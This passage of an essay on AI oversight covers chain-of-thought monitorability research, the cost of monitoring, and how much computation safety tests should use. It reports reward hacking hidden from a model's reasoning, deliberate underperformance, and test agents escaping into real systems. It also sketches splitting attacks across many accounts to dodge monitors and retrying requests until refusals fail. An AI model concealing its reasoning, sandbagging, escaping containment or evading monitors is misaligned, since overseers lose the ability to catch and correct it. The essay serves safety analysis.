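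A model may also do worse in a test than it could. Many models refuse dangerous requests, so a low success rate can reflect good safety training rather than a lack of ability. If the next version refuses more often, the measured rate will fall while the ability grows, and the forecast will get the direction of change wrong. A model that deliberately hid its abilities would be harder to deal with, because its failures wouldn't be independent. It could fail 100,000 times in a row and succeed as soon as it had a reason to. Fine-tuning might bring the ability out, but Snell and colleagues don't know whether it reveals abilities a model already has or speeds up the learning of new ones.

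Finally, computation may be a small part of a dangerous project's cost. If each attempt takes $1,000 of computation and $9,000 of laboratory work, a 13-fold fall in the price of computation lowers the cost of an attempt from $10,000 to about $9,080. The warning period for such a project would depend mostly on how quickly laboratory work gets cheaper, or on whether a better model needs fewer attempts.

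## Would anyone see a dangerous capability when it first appears?

Forecasters can only work from successes that somebody has noticed. Anthropic knew that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in cryptography because the company had paid for the run and was waiting for the result. If a criminal group had done the same through a rented account, Anthropic might have had little evidence except the model's written reasoning, mixed in with the reasoning it produced for every other user.

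Anthropic could have stopped such a group only if the reasoning showed what the model was doing and someone able to act was reading it or using a program to check it. Reasoning showed quite a lot in models up to the end of 2025 and seems to show less in newer ones. Whether anyone is checking it depends mostly on where the model runs.

### How much the reasoning reveals

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) is the broadest measurement so far. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behavior. The monitor is usually a second language model. The property can be misconduct, such as cheating on a programming task, or something harmless, such as which theorem the model used. OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them, of three kinds:

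- Intervention tests change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning of why the model's behavior changed.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to work out which one the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use a fact about the result that researchers can check for themselves, such as whether a program cheats. The monitor has to predict that fact.

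The score, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, is a simple product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}.$$

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores $1 \times 0 = 0$, one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25, and one with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.81.

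In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Korbak and colleagues had given a reason to expect this. Training rewards the final result and mostly doesn't reward or penalize the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave.

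OpenAI also found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. This is good news if new capabilities first appear through extended reasoning, because the runs in which they appear would also give a monitor the most reasoning to examine.

Models were easier to monitor on some subjects than others. Monitors did very badly on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning shows that it is telling users what they want to hear. Agreeing with someone takes no calculation, so a model probably has little need to write about it in its reasoning.

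Another worry was that reinforcement learning would make reasoning less readable, for instance because length limits push models to write less. In two of OpenAI's largest training runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little. But these are only two runs, and OpenAI doesn't rule out that much longer training would reduce monitorability.

Researchers at a second company, Google DeepMind, reached a similar result by another method. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the same answer. Leading models scored well on both measures when given difficult tests. The researchers note that this measures how models reason by default, not how they would reason if they were trying to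 evade a monitor.

OpenAI acknowledges limits to the tests in its study. Each test covers a single aspect of reasoning, the situations may be unrealistic, and models may recognize that they are being tested. As models become better behaved, the tests also have fewer cases of misconduct to draw on.

New capabilities pose a further problem because the monitor in these tests is set up to look for something specified in advance. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a web browser that no earlier model could have found. Its reasoning will probably look like any other competent security review, and it will look the same whether the user maintains the browser or plans to attack it. A monitor can accurately report that the model is analyzing memory errors and still miss that the ability is new and that the user plans an attack. Someone has to compare the run with what earlier models could do and find out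 who the user is.

### The monitorability tax

Larger models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. To measure how this affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pre-training compute varied by a factor of 100, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. It ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort, then compared how easy the models were to monitor when they were equally capable, judged by their average score on three standard tests.

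A company could often run a smaller model at high reasoning effort instead of a larger one at low effort. The smaller model did about as well and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". It also uses the term for the small loss of capability when a company with a fixed budget chooses the smaller model.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

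| Choice | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | $1 | 60% | 0.50 |
| Small model, high effort | $3 | 60% | 0.80 |
| Large model, more effort | $3 | 64% | 0.65 |

The small model costs $2 more per task than the cheapest choice for the same results, and its results are four percentage points worse than those from spending $3 on the large model. A company might accept either drawback for an agent with access to a hospital's computers, but not for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

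The experiment is better evidence for the general pattern than for any specific estimate of the trade-off. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results differed substantially from the others' pattern, perhaps by chance. The capability tests resembled the training material, so the trade-off could be different for unfamiliar work. The comparison also ignores waiting time, which can be long when a small model reasons at length.

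The smaller model at high effort is close to what the forecast describes, an existing model that reasons at length to match what a newer one can do easily. If a dangerous capability arrives this way, overseers will first see it in its more readable form. It will then become harder to monitor as newer models need less reasoning for the same task.

A company can use a smaller model in place of a larger one only for tasks the smaller model can do. Six older models failed all 40 attempts at AISI's simulated network attack, so none of them could have replaced Mythos Preview on that task with any amount of extra computation AISI tried. An attacker has no reason to pay more for a model that is easier to monitor. Only the provider can impose that cost, for example by restricting its largest model to a few trusted customers.

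### Reasoning that leaves things out

A chain of thought can be incomplete, or even dishonest, and still reveal what the model did. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested how often this happens. METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B math problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A correct answer meant that the model had used the clue, and using it stood in for behavior that an overseer would want to catch. The 131 clues ranged from plainly stated answers to small puzzles, and METR measured how well each model could decode each clue without written reasoning.

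The results depended on the standard METR used to judge the reasoning. Under a strict standard, the model had to mention that it used the clue, and models often didn't, even with complicated clues. Under a relaxed standard, the model only had to show every major step. If the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", for example, the model might write that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then add 7. That gives a false source for the idea, but a reader can still see each step of the calculation.

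By the relaxed standard, METR found almost nothing hidden. Models could not use some of the clues without a chain of thought. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and it may have mislabeled those three.

METR then used OpenAI's o3 as a detector, giving it the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asking whether the model had really solved the problem. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest ones. It also caught 99% of the runs that used clues models could decode without writing anything. That is much better than one might expect from the hint experiments, in which models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. It probably helped that an honest solution to a hard problem includes a lot of written work, so its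 absence is suspicious. If a model quietly leaves a weakness in some code, its written reasoning might not have such an obvious gap.

METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may also have made them mention the clues more. To test this effect, METR ran a competition to find prompts that would make models hide their reasoning, and expert prompters at the company Gray Swan spent another 119 hours trying. METR reports that its results held up against these modest efforts, but the models were from 2025 and nobody had trained them to hide anything.

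*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures in cases where a model can't reach its answer without written reasoning, which METR's result might seem to make safe. The paper examines whether a monitor can identify the key factors that influenced the answer. For example, a model might need to write out a long calculation to assess a loan application but never mention that the applicant's name influenced its decision.

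The working-memory argument explains why a model has to write down the steps of a difficult task, but it doesn't show that the model has to write down its reasons for taking them. The steps are usually enough to catch an attack on a computer network, since a monitor can stop an agent that is stealing passwords, whatever its reasons. But sabotage can look like an honest mistake, and then the model's reasons may be the only evidence of it.

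Extended reasoning can also mean making many attempts at a problem instead of one long one. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested whether this makes reasoning more faithful. Four models made 1, 5 or 20 attempts at each of 100 grade-school mathematics problems, and a vote decided the answer. Mehta counted a chain of thought as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave immediately. This measure is the reverse of the match rate, so a model that is good at the test looks unfaithful, which is the weakness Bentham and colleagues identified.

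| Model | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model and suggests that Claude overthinks when it makes several attempts. The jump for Claude is hard to believe because each attempt is separate, so making more of them shouldn't change how faithful they are on average.

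The figures are also inconsistent with each other. With one attempt, 78% of Claude's reasoned answers were correct and 27% differed from its immediate answers, so at least 51% of the immediate answers must have been correct. With five attempts, only 11% of the reasoned answers matched the immediate ones. If each attempt was about as accurate as before, at most a third of the immediate answers were correct, even though the model got the same questions and instructions. A measurement error seems more likely than a real change in how Claude reasons.

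So the study gives little reason to think that repeated attempts make reasoning more or less honest, but they do give a monitor more chances to detect a problem. If it has an independent 30% chance of detecting one in each attempt, the probability that it does so at least once in 20 attempts is $1 - 0.7^{20}$, or more than 99.9%.

### Training that puts pressure on the reasoning

All of this assumes that training put no direct pressure on the model's chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a training run that did, which Google analyzed for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

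By the end of training, the model used words related to hacking 61% less often, but signs of hacking in its solutions had become 26% more common, according to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase means 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, the number that the model discussed openly fell from 89 to 80, while the number it kept out of its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Although total hacking rose, an overseer who counted open hacks would have seen a 10% drop, and one who searched for suspicious words would have seen a much bigger drop.

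In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure probably caused the silence. The run was small and separate from any of Google's products, so the effect on a leading model could be larger or smaller. Most of the hacks also remained visible. If each hack had a 36.4% chance of being silent, a model that hacked three times during a project would be silent about all three only about 5% of the time. The real figure would be higher if, as is probable, a model that hides one hack is more likely to hide the next.

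A developer that sees cheating in a model's reasoning may be tempted to train the model not to write such things, which could hide the cheating without stopping it. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in January 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, recommended that developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice", all else equal, and publish tests of how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. These recommendations are voluntary, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company follows them.

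Research on whether models can control what they write in their reasoning has been fairly reassuring. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found this ability weak. But Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some kinds of training can strengthen it. They also found that better pre-training and some design changes let models do more without written reasoning. They call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

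That view is gloomier than the one OpenAI took eleven months earlier, and the UK government's testers at AISI share it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on AISI's pre-release tests of leading models. It finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The good results from 2025 therefore may not hold for the models most likely to show a new dangerous capability.

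### Who is reading?

Developers can see the most. When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company has access to all of its reasoning and can stop the run or close the account. But people can read only a tiny part of that reasoning. One attempt at AISI's network attack could use up to 100 million tokens. If a tenth of those were reasoning, that would be about 7.5 million words, which would take a person about 500 hours to read.

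Other models therefore have to do most of the reading, and they make mistakes. Suppose a company runs a million agents a day, of which 100 are doing something dangerous, and has a detector as good as METR's. The detector would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous runs but also raise about 38,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in nearly 400 would be real. Rechecking every alarm with a second detector that was equally good and made independent mistakes would leave about 1,540 alarms, of which one in 16 would be real, and people could review that many. In practice, the two detectors would probably make some of the same mistakes.

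OpenAI found that monitors do better when they are larger or reason for longer, and that extra reasoning helps a monitor more if it has access to the chain of thought. A company can therefore improve oversight by using more computation. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that many monitoring techniques are new, and that people don't yet understand well how effective they are.

The reading also has to happen in time. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The agents had internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes made before the tests resumed, including monitoring them as they run. If an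 institute whose job is to look for dangerous capabilities had not been monitoring its agents adequately, a busy company with thousands of agents may not be doing so either.

Customers often see less of a model's reasoning than its developer does. In *Massive Regression*, a user on Google's developer forum complained that Google had replaced the full reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries. The user had been able to notice from the full reasoning when the model misunderstood a request, and had found franker criticism of their work there than in the final answer. Companies presumably hide the reasoning partly because rivals could train their own models on it. To compare its models with other companies' models, OpenAI used three from those companies that gave access to their full chains of thought.

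Customers can ask a model what it has done, but its reply is a poor substitute for its reasoning. OpenAI tried follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave a monitor either the model's reply alone or the reply with the reasoning the model produced while answering. The monitor did considerably better when it also had the reasoning. A business that sees only summaries and replies is therefore less likely to notice when an agent working for it starts doing something new.

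Some of the first successes came from unreleased models, which won gold at the mathematical olympiad and produced the 372 mathematics results, so for a while only their developers knew what these models could do. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

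AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise says that risks are now emerging earlier, while AI is still in development. Developers have full access to the reasoning at this stage, but access alone doesn't prevent harm. The OpenAI models that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 were running inside the company, yet they compromised systems at Hugging Face.

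Government testers could also check models for dangerous capabilities before release, if companies let them. Ross Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (IT Pro, September 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Without outside testers, the public learns about an unreleased model's abilities only when its developer announces them or somebody leaks them.

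At the other extreme, people download some models and run them on their own computers. Only the person running the model can read its reasoning, all of which is visible to them, so if that person is the attacker, nobody is monitoring it.

| Where the model runs | Who can read its full reasoning | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside its developer, before release | The developer | The developer |
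| On a company's servers, for customers | The company, and some customers | The company, or a customer whose agent has gone wrong |
| On a user's own computers | The user | The user |

For now, the lag in downloadable models' cybersecurity abilities protects against this. Epoch AI estimated that lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. Mythos Preview came out in April, so by this estimate a downloadable model would have had similar abilities by about October or November. The lag is an average, and downloadable models may take longer to catch up at building working exploits, where Mythos stood out most.

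An attacker with enough money doesn't have to wait until a capability is cheap. Once a downloadable model can do the task on a large budget, the attacker can run it with nobody watching, perhaps seven months after a closed model first managed it. Any time the developer spends testing the closed model before release adds to those months. For an overseer, this period matters more than the full warning period, which is 15 months for a capability that costs 25 times the ordinary price.

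### Does the cost keep the early users few?

Extended reasoning costs money, which is one reason for optimism. If the first success takes $100,000 of computation, few people will pay for it, and most of those who do will be developers, governments and large companies. A company that sells access to its models can also look closely at the customers with very large bills, and if there are only a few hundred of them, it doesn't need a perfect detector.

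The argument holds for the most expensive runs, such as Anthropic's work on cryptography, but many others cost much less. The thousand runs in which Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw cost just under $20,000 in total, which a criminal group could afford. Fort's weekend of scanning operating systems for new flaws cost less than $100, which is too little for a billing department to notice.

Prices also keep falling, by an average of 13-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 in a year and $600 in two. Perhaps only a few dozen organizations could afford the run at first, but almost anyone could two years later.

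An attacker can also hide a large bill by splitting it across accounts. The thousand OpenBSD runs cost about $20 each, so somebody with 200 accounts could do five runs on each for about $100 per account, roughly what an enthusiastic programmer might spend in a month. The scaffold would run on the attacker's own computer, send files to the accounts and collect the results. In each account's reasoning, a monitor would see only a careful review of a few files, and would have five chances to notice something instead of a thousand.

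How well a user can hide work by dividing it among accounts depends on the kind of extended reasoning. Separate attempts are easy to divide because they are independent. One long chain of thought is harder to divide, because an account that continues the work needs notes on what came before, and a monitor can read those notes too. Most of the early successes on existing models came from many attempts or an elaborate scaffold, such as Greenblatt's thousands of programs for each visual puzzle or AISLE's system for finding old flaws. These methods are therefore the most likely way for a dangerous capability to appear first in an existing model, and they are also among the easiest to hide.

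Companies can respond by comparing accounts rather than reviewing each one alone. Two hundred accounts that share payment details, or send nearly identical instructions about different files from the same program, would stand out. The attacker could then vary the instructions and divide the work among several companies' models, and each company would see only its own share unless they exchanged information. Developers know what they asked for and how much they spent in their own experiments, so they are much more likely to see a dangerous capability there than when a customer is quietly using a model.

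## How much computation should safety tests allow?

A developer that tests its own models is well placed to find a dangerous capability early, but only if its test budget is large enough for the capability to appear. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network in 0.5% of its attempts, at $50 per attempt. A safety test of ten attempts has about a 95% chance ($0.995^{10}$) of missing the capability, so the developer will probably release the model as safe after testing only what it can do with $500 of computation. Somebody who later spends $10,000 on 200 attempts has a 63% chance of getting in at least once.

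A better scaffold can have the same effect with no extra spending. If a better scaffold raises the success rate to 5%, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one success. Developers do much of their testing before release, when outsiders haven't had a chance to build such a scaffold.

### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

In early 2026 this problem caused a public argument, when critics objected that Google had published no safety results with an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models spend far more computation on each question. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that plain Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and that an early version of Deep Think scored 45.1% at 100 times the cost. Google's February announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports that the upgraded version scored 84.6%.

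The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's reply to the critics. Brown thought they were missing the point, because anybody willing to build a scaffold that used even more computation could already get abilities far beyond Deep Think's. Most safety frameworks dated from about 2023, before extra computation at run time made much difference. Brown wanted developers to measure what a model can do with, for example, $1,000 of computation and a really good scaffold. If that were normal practice, releasing Deep Think would probably have changed little for safety, except that casual users could have got a good scaffold more easily.

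thezvi didn't think this excused Google. If outsiders could build an equally good scaffold, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one when it first released the model. If Google's scaffold was better than theirs, it needed its own tests. Working out how to spend $1,000 usefully is also a large part of the difficulty, so a company that sells a ready-made $1,000 query gives malicious customers something they didn't have before.

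But the argument began from a mistaken premise. According to thezvi, the upgraded Deep Think ran on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, not on the Gemini 3 Pro that Google had already tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so the new model accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the upgraded Deep Think, and the extra computation accounts for only 7.5.

According to thezvi, Google said that the upgrade had not triggered the requirements of its safety framework, but that the company had run additional tests anyway. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports results for Deep Think. In cybersecurity, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it after accounting for the cost of computation. Even with a lot of computation, there was no sign that Deep Think made the model more capable.

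So a developer can use a lot of computation on the wrong kind of reasoning and learn little. But Deep Think is only one scaffold, which Google promotes for science, research and engineering, and an attacker would build one for breaking into computers. AISI's cyber tests, in which agents worked for tens of millions of tokens, found abilities that tests with smaller token limits missed. Google's model card compares results with and without Deep Think only for cybersecurity. For biology and AI research it gives only the Deep Think results, so readers can't tell how much difference the extra computation made.

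Brown's general argument doesn't depend on this example. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown argues that a single score per model hides trends that matter for safety. Brown proposes plotting performance against computation, and safety frameworks that account for realistic use of large amounts of computation.

### What the developers promise

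OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. All three companies allow to some degree for dangerous capabilities that a model might show only when given more computation, but none specifies how much money or how many tokens a test should use.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
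|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in tests | Highest settings and best available scaffolds | "Appropriate" scaffolds and computation | Not specified in the main text |
| Allowance for later gains | Treats one round of tests as a lower bound | Sets alert thresholds below the critical level | Discusses risks in regular reports |
| Return to a released model | After significant changes in how people can use it, or as needed | When a new version is materially more capable | In a report every three to six months |

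OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed rules on elicitation. It says tests should approximate everything a plausible adversary could get out of the model. Testers use a version that almost never refuses, and they should also try fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI regards a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. It promises to watch for better elicitation techniques and reassess its tests "as needed", so OpenAI decides whether a new scaffold built by someone else justifies a reassessment.

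OpenAI may soon replace this version of the framework. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising it after Astra had come close to a critical level of cyber capability. In September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) still applied the existing thresholds and classified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The definition doesn't mention cost, so a model that needed $10 million per flaw would seem to qualify as much as one that needed $100.

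Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies more on a margin of safety. Google sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, to flag a model that may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If the margin is wide enough, it could account for larger computation budgets as well as better models. Ord estimates that a hundredfold increase in run-time computation often raises a score from about 20% to about 80%. If the critical level were a score of 80% and attackers could use 100 times as much computation as the testers, Google would need an alert threshold of about 20%.

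Google also acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than it puts into assessing the risk. But it mainly reassesses risk when a later version of the model has materially greater abilities. If somebody builds a better scaffold for the same weights, there is no later version to prompt a new assessment, so Google would have to notice the change through the monitoring it promises to do after release.

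Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) handles this better in one respect, because Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly available models, so it will review old models even if they haven't changed. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to repeat its capability tests with a larger budget each time, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

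Anthropic includes cost in its threshold for automated AI research. Models would meet this threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at "competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of 5. A model that could do the work at 65 times the cost of the staff would not count. If prices fell at the average rate of 13-fold a year, the same work would fall within the limit a year later. Running a high-budget test and recording the result could give Anthropic that year to prepare.

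### Why training-compute thresholds miss this

Lawmakers have often used a different measure, the amount of computation that went into training a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers have extra safety duties for general-purpose models that took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's models under the Act, depends on legal compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

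A threshold like this is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the training computation before the model exists. But the figure doesn't include the computation people later use to run the model. Suppose one developer trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations and another uses a tenth as much, well below the threshold. If using 25 times as many run-time tokens makes up for a tenfold difference in training, the smaller model could match the larger one on many tasks. To get the same protection from both, a lawmaker would have to consider how people run the models as well as how developers trained them.

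In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, written for GovAI, Ord argues that as run-time computation drives more of a system's performance, thresholds for training computation may become less useful for deciding which models need extra scrutiny. Run-time computation also doesn't need the large central data centers that the biggest training runs require, so regulators lose another thing they could watch.

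Training thresholds are probably still useful. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training computation scored higher at any given run-time budget, and that the best performance required large amounts of both. The first system to reach a dangerous ability will therefore probably be above the threshold. The threshold is more likely to miss smaller models that later reach the same ability by using more run-time computation. It is a reasonable way to decide which developers must run careful tests, but not how much computation those tests should use.

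### Reporting a curve instead of a score

The simplest improvement is to report success at many budgets instead of one, as Brown proposes. Two models might each solve 10% of a set of cyber tasks with a million tokens, but with 100 million tokens one might solve 12% and the other 50%. The two models would pose very different risks, but a test that stops at a million tokens would give them the same score.

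A tester can measure every point on the curve with one set of runs. Each run continues to the largest budget, and the tester records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. A run that first succeeds after 8 million tokens counts as a failure at 5 million and a success at 10 million. This works best if the model isn't told its budget, because a model told that it has few tokens may use a quicker plan.

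AISI already shows how performance changes with the token budget. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on public software tests. On one of them, TerminalBench, performance was still rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations usually report. AISI thinks a reliable estimate for difficult tasks may take tens of millions of tokens per attempt, with several repeats.

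Testers should choose the scaffold as carefully as the computation budget. AISI's simple scaffold is good for comparing models because it gives them all the same help, but a safety test should also include the best scaffold the testers can build or find for the task. Otherwise, performance may level off because the scaffold fails to preserve earlier work, even though the model could have gone further.

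### How far should the curve go?

A reasonable upper limit is what a plausible attacker could achieve before the developer tests again. If the attacker has $A$ dollars to spend on computation, the test should cover

$$B = A \times c \times s,$$

where $c$ is how many times cheaper the model will become to run in that period, and $s$ is how many times less computation it will need with a better scaffold.

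Suppose the developer is worried about a criminal group with $100,000 and will test again in six months. It expects the model to become half as expensive to run and scaffolds to become twice as efficient by then, so $c = s = 2$. The group could then do what would cost $400,000 today. (Epoch AI's average price trend would give $c = \sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$, but part of that price drop comes from newer models, which should get their own tests.) If one attempt at a network attack today uses 100 million tokens at $10 per million, the group could afford 400 attempts in six months.

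The developer needs more than 400 attempts to show that the group would probably fail. Let $p$ be the success rate at which an attacker with $n$ attempts has an even chance, so that $(1-p)^n = 0.5$. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the tester needs $N$ failures in a row, where $(1-p)^N = 0.05$. Taking logarithms and dividing gives

$$\frac{N}{n} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.5} \approx 4.3.$$

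| Attacker's money | Value at today's prices after six months | Attacker's attempts | Failures the tester needs | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $80,000 | 80 | 346 | $346,000 |
| $100,000 | $400,000 | 400 | 1,729 | $1.7 million |
| $3 million | $12 million | 12,000 | about 52,000 | $52 million |

The tester has to pay for about four times as many attempts as the attacker can make, whatever the attacker's budget. Ruling out even a 10% chance of the attacker succeeding would take 28 times as many. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training can probably afford $1.7 million for a few important tasks, especially since it pays its own running costs rather than the market price, but it is unlikely to pay $52 million for each one. Yet $3 million is a realistic sum for some attackers. Anthropic has teams with millions of dollars in mind for its threshold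 on new biological and chemical weapons.

Testing stages separately can be much cheaper. An attacker with 12,000 attempts has an even chance of success if the model succeeds about once in 17,000 attempts. If the attack has five equally hard stages, the model passes each one about 14% of the time. A tester can estimate that rate fairly well from 100 attempts per stage. If a stage costs a fifth as much as the whole attack, testing the stages separately costs $100,000 instead of $52 million.

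Estimates from testing the stages of an attack separately are probably too high, which is safer than underestimating the risk. But they could be too low if the model finds a route the testers hadn't thought of. The developer should therefore test both the full attack and its stages, with a few hundred attempts at the full attack and many more at each stage.

Safety tests for models with downloadable weights need to account for a longer period of future progress. A developer can add safeguards to its own service if a later test finds a dangerous capability, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. If $c$ and $s$ both doubled every six months for two years, each would reach 16, and $100,000 would achieve what takes $25.6 million today. Gains from scaffolds would probably slow down well before then, but a developer that wants to release weights still has to leave a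 much wider margin.

### Testing without written reasoning

Further tests should measure what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) explains how the results could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first shows that the model can't do the dangerous task without a chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch the reasoning the task requires.

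A test of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning can use the same tasks as the ordinary tests, but the result may be too high or too low. The test will overestimate this ability if the model still writes out reasoning, such as in its reply or in code comments. It will underestimate the ability if the testers leave out filler tokens that would have helped or, as Schulz warns, if the model deliberately does badly.

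Plotting results across a range of budgets is useful here too. A model that succeeds silently in 2% of its attempts will usually look safe in a test with five attempts, but an attacker who can try 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one silent success. The monitor might still notice the failed attempts from the model's actions, so the developer would need to test whether the monitor can catch them without any reasoning to read.

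If a model fails a task without a chain of thought at every realistic computation budget but succeeds with one, reading its reasoning is a sensible safeguard. Once its performance without a chain of thought starts to rise, the developer has to rely more on watching the model's actions and limiting its access. Astra's ability to do tasks without a chain of thought jumped, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model will hold for the next.

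### Expense, delay and danger

Such tests take time as well as money. If a model writes 100 tokens per second, writing 10 million tokens takes about 28 hours, and 100 million takes nearly 12 days. Separate attempts can run at the same time, but the steps within one attempt must run in order. OpenAI gives more frequent releases as a reason to use automated tests that it can repeat quickly, with occasional "deep dives" such as laboratory studies to check them. A developer could test every release with a low token limit and run longer tests only if the success rate is still rising at that limit.

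Long tests of dangerous abilities can also cause harm. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a later experiment that used the hardest tasks from that test and planted false targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

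A larger budget gives a model more chances to do something like this. If a model tries to escape in one attempt in 1,000, it has an 82% chance of doing so at least once in 1,729 attempts. Developers therefore need stronger isolation and constant monitoring before they extend their tests. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation. At that rate, the $1.7 million test in the table would cost about $2.1 million.

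A more basic objection is that testing has no natural end. Scores that are still rising at $400,000 of computation may keep rising at $4 million, and scores that have levelled off may rise again with a better scaffold. Developers could stop at an attacker's likely budget, but they would have to estimate what criminals and governments might spend, and two developers would probably choose different figures. They could still publish the scores at each level of spending, the scaffold and the point at which they stopped, so that readers worried about a richer attacker can see how much remains untested.

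Tests with refusals removed also overstate what an ordinary customer could do. In tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. If each request independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, ten requests would give a 59% chance that at least one did. The company may close the account before a request gets through, so it should test its safeguards against a persistent attacker as well as testing the model without safeguards.

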